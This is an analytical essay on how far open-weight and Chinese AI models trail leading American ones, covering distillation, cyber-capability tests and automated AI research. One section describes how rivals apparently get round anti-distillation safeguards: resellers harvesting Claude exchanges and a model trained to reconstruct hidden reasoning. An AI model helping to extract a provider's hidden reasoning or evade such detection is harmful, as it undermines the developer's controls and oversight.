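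His economic claim is easier to check. He thought growth in the leading countries might reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade their output would dwarf that of the countries behind. If two economies started at the same size and grew at 30 and 3 percent a year, the faster one would be about ten times as large after ten years. If the leader grew at 20 percent instead, it would be between four and five times as large. These gaps are enormous by historical standards, though far smaller than Sytsma's hundredfold gap. The calculations assume that the follower copies nothing from the leader for a decade.

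A larger economy doesn't necessarily give a country control over its rivals. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, yet the United States can't dictate to Russia on matters that Russia considers vital, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. An economic lead on the scale that Davidson describes would probably also produce better weapons, which might eventually overcome a nuclear deterrent. Until then, a follower with nuclear weapons could refuse to give way even if it fell far behind economically.

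## What measured gaps between AI developers show so far

If one company automated its AI research today, its nearest rivals would be months behind. Researchers have measured these lags since 2023 by giving many AI systems the same tests. Most estimates fall between three and nine months, and much of the variation comes from how researchers decide when a follower has caught up.

### Open and closed models

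Most of the measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. A model is a trained AI system, and its weights are the numbers that training produces. DeepSeek, Z.ai and most other leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

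Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on more than 50 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months and 8 index points behind the best closed one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the average gap since January 2023 was three months and 7 points. The later averages cover only five months, so the increase may be noise.

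For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule shortens the measured lag, which grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright.

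The 8-point gap also suggests a lag longer than four months. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

A lag also looks shorter on the day a follower releases a new model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on another index after 3.4 months. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had come out a week before GLM-5.2 and scored 60 to its 51. The lag then grows daily until the next open model appears.

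The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking ability of AI models because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model with dangerous skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, the hardest of which usually need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

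Both models did worse in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as one seven months older that was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the follower seemed to be catching up. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on an index of hacking tests. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the lag may not have grown, but it was not clearly still shrinking.

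### How often the top place changes hands

Epoch AI also counted how long each model held the top score on its index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

These leads belong to individual models, and companies often replace their own leading model. By the release dates in Epoch's data, OpenAI held the top score from 16 April to 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it. Epoch counts those seven months as four leads, because OpenAI released four record-setting models in that time. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score as a new lead. For example, GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score only half a point higher, much less than the uncertainty in either score.

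The United States has stayed in the lead. According to Epoch AI, every model that set a new record between 2023 and late 2025 was American, and in June 2026 the best American model was still about 8 points ahead of the best Chinese one.

### The United States and China

On the same index, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch treated two models as level here if their scores were within one point, a stricter rule than it used for open and closed models. This probably explains part of the difference between the seven-month Chinese lag and the three-month open-model lag. Open American models, such as Meta's Llama series, also shorten the open-model lag but not the Chinese one.

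The one-point rule gives a similar result when applied to Epoch's scores from June 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May, scored within a point of Gemini 3 Pro, which had lost the lead on 11 December. By this measure, China was about five months behind when Alibaba released the model, and between six and seven months behind by the end of June.

Estimates from late 2026 disagree more. In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the US-China gap at 3 percent. Washington Hispanic's *China reduce a solo 3% la brecha con EE.UU. en IA* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks, against 83.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The gap had been 15 percent at the start of the year and 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, calls the 3 percent gap the lowest on record.

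By late November, Ahmed expected the gap to widen to as much as nine months as export controls and measures against copying took effect (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, 2026). Ahmed cites scores of 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This 28 percent gap is nine times the one Bloomberg Intelligence reported.

Two other estimates are close to Epoch's average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months. ChinaTalk relies largely on Epoch, so its figure is not an independent check.

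| Comparison | Period or date | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, simulated network attack | July 2026 | nearly 7 months |
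| GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general index | January 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

### How followers keep up

Chinese developers stay this close with far less computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how performance has grown with computing power in the past, the institute calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which is about twice the measured lead.

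Published work helps followers make up some of the difference. Researchers read their competitors' blog posts and papers, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's work on reasoning models, and ideas also spread through social contact. A follower can then spend its computing power on methods already known to work. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers sell new training data and practice tasks to the leading laboratories at a high price, and often sell them to others months later for much less.

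Researchers returning to China have done less to shorten American leads than the best-known cases suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* names two prominent researchers who returned from the United States, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less computing power to offer. A few people can carry a great deal of knowledge, as Samuel Slater did, so a low rate of return doesn't prove that little knowledge went with them. Moves within the United States have probably done more to shorten the leads of individual companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, whose model ended GPT-4's long lead.

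Followers can also train their models on answers from a leader's model, a method called distillation. Answers that include the reasoning behind them are the most useful. Distillation lets the follower skip much of the expensive trial and error by which the leader's model learned to solve the problems.

The IFP estimates that distillation gives Chinese developers about six and a half months of progress, which would account for the whole difference between the expected lead and the measured one. A ChinaTalk article puts the total gain from following somewhat higher, because theft, published research and cheaper data also help, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all. These figures are rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation improves a model, and some of it comes from DeepSeek's own experiments.

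Epoch's data give some support to the idea that a follower needs less computing power than the leader it matches. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, and Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computing power to train it. However, Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Training methods also improve every year, so a new model would need less computing power to match an old one even if nobody copied anything.

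### Accusations of copying

Anthropic has twice accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude. In February 2026 it reported about 16 million exchanges between Claude and accounts it linked to Chinese laboratories. About 13 million of them came from MiniMax, which had focused on multi-step programming tasks. In September it accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges and Xiaomi of gathering its customers' coding sessions.

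Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, according to Ahmed. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Anthropic wants a larger American lead and tighter controls on China, while the Chinese companies want credit for their own research. Anthropic can observe the traffic to its own service, so its counts deserve some trust. But it can't see how the companies used the service's answers, or how good their models would have been without them.

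The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have since made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and using software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent. Nobody outside the two companies has published a check of either figure.

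ChinaTalk doubts that hiding the reasoning will be enough, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, many of the model's actions run on the customer's own computer, where they stay visible, and a rival can test whether the code works without knowing the reasoning behind it.

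Distillation may transfer some skills better than others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind the leading American models at hacking, and suggests distillation may be why. A model trained on Claude's answers would learn little about the requests Claude refuses, which may include the most dangerous kinds of hacking.

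### What the lags leave out

The gap between two models' scores shrinks automatically as both approach the maximum. If a perfect LiveBench score is 100, Fable 5.1 fell 16.6 points short and DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short. That means DeepSeek's model missed 14 percent more points, although its score was only 3 percent lower. Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, which show the gap narrowing from 15 percent to 3 percent, therefore probably overstate how much DeepSeek caught up.

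Developers can also aim their training at public tests. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same analysis notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often protect their questions by running open Chinese models through outside companies, which may run them badly.

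A developer's own test results need particular care. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known security flaws. Z.ai had supplied comparisons showing its model close to the best American ones, but two months later Epoch estimated that the model was six to seven months behind.

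Epoch dates a model from its public release, which understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs sooner. A ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months. But Z.ai, a Chinese company, also held back GLM-5.3 at first, giving it only to selected security partners.

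Withholding a model may also protect the lead, because rivals who can't use it can't train on its answers. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies waited six more months before each release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the balance between them might hardly change.

A lag in test scores also doesn't measure how many people use a model or how much computing power its owner can use to run it. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

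But Chinese models are cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A user with a fixed budget could therefore give the weaker model many more attempts.

A model several months behind the leader can still do serious damage. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders need to know what the trailing model can do, however far ahead the leader is.

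### What a four-month lag is worth

The size of the performance gap created by a four-month lag depends on how fast models are improving. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for hacking tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

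A quantity that doubles every eight months grows at a log rate *g* of about 1.04 a year. Putting that rate and a lag *L* of a third of a year into the formula e^(gL) gives

e^(1.04 × 1/3) ≈ 1.4.

The leader can therefore handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the follower. The table repeats the calculation for a seven-month lag, close to Epoch's average for China, and for the 13-month lag that the IFP expected from computing power alone. The Epoch index rises in a straight line, so its gaps are measured in points rather than ratios.

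| Published rate of progress | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at a 7-month lag | Gap at a 13-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index rises 14 points a year | 5 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| Task length doubles every 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| Task length doubles every 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 4.9 times |

A five-point gap is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months apart in 2025. Users would notice it, but it is far smaller than the gap between the armies in the Gulf War.

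Using more computing power to run a model can matter as much as having a newer one. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of tasks that took experts 3.1 hours. When the testers let it retry its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, it completed half of tasks that took experts 10.5 hours. If this task length doubles every 5.7 months, the increase equals about ten months of progress. A leader with 16 times the computing power could therefore have a larger advantage in use than the lag between its models and its rival's suggests.

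### Whether automated research is widening the gaps

The best evidence on how much AI research is already automated comes from the companies that do it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic made the measurement itself and acknowledged using its own models to rate the work.

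A rise from 1 to 26 percent in six months is very fast, but research speed would rise by much less. Suppose the work that AI now does used to take 26 percent of the time and now takes none, while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with tasks that people lead and lets a laboratory try ideas it would otherwise have skipped. It could also be smaller if checking the AI's work takes much time.

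Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. This result is also self-reported, but it deserves more weight than the 26 percent figure because a company that sells AI for research had an incentive to announce a doubling.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

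Also in September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops from better AI to faster research were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. Acceleration continues only if each round of improvement speeds up research by at least as much as the one before. If one round made research 10 percent faster, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain would level off at about 20 percent.

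The measured gaps are consistent with that judgement so far. Epoch's top score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, with no visible acceleration in 2026. The Chinese lag averaged about seven months up to 2025 and was about the same in late 2026, although Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew more than 25-fold during the year. RAND's condition for divergence is that the gap feeds its own growth, and these figures show no sign of that. Ahmed's estimate of nine months would mean a larger gap if it proves right, but Ahmed attributes it to export controls and the crackdown on distillation, not to automated research.

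However, these measurements would be slow to show a change. Companies use their best models internally for months before the public can test them, so a speed-up that began in August 2026 might not appear in the measured lags until 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would see it earlier in their own records, but outsiders would have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.
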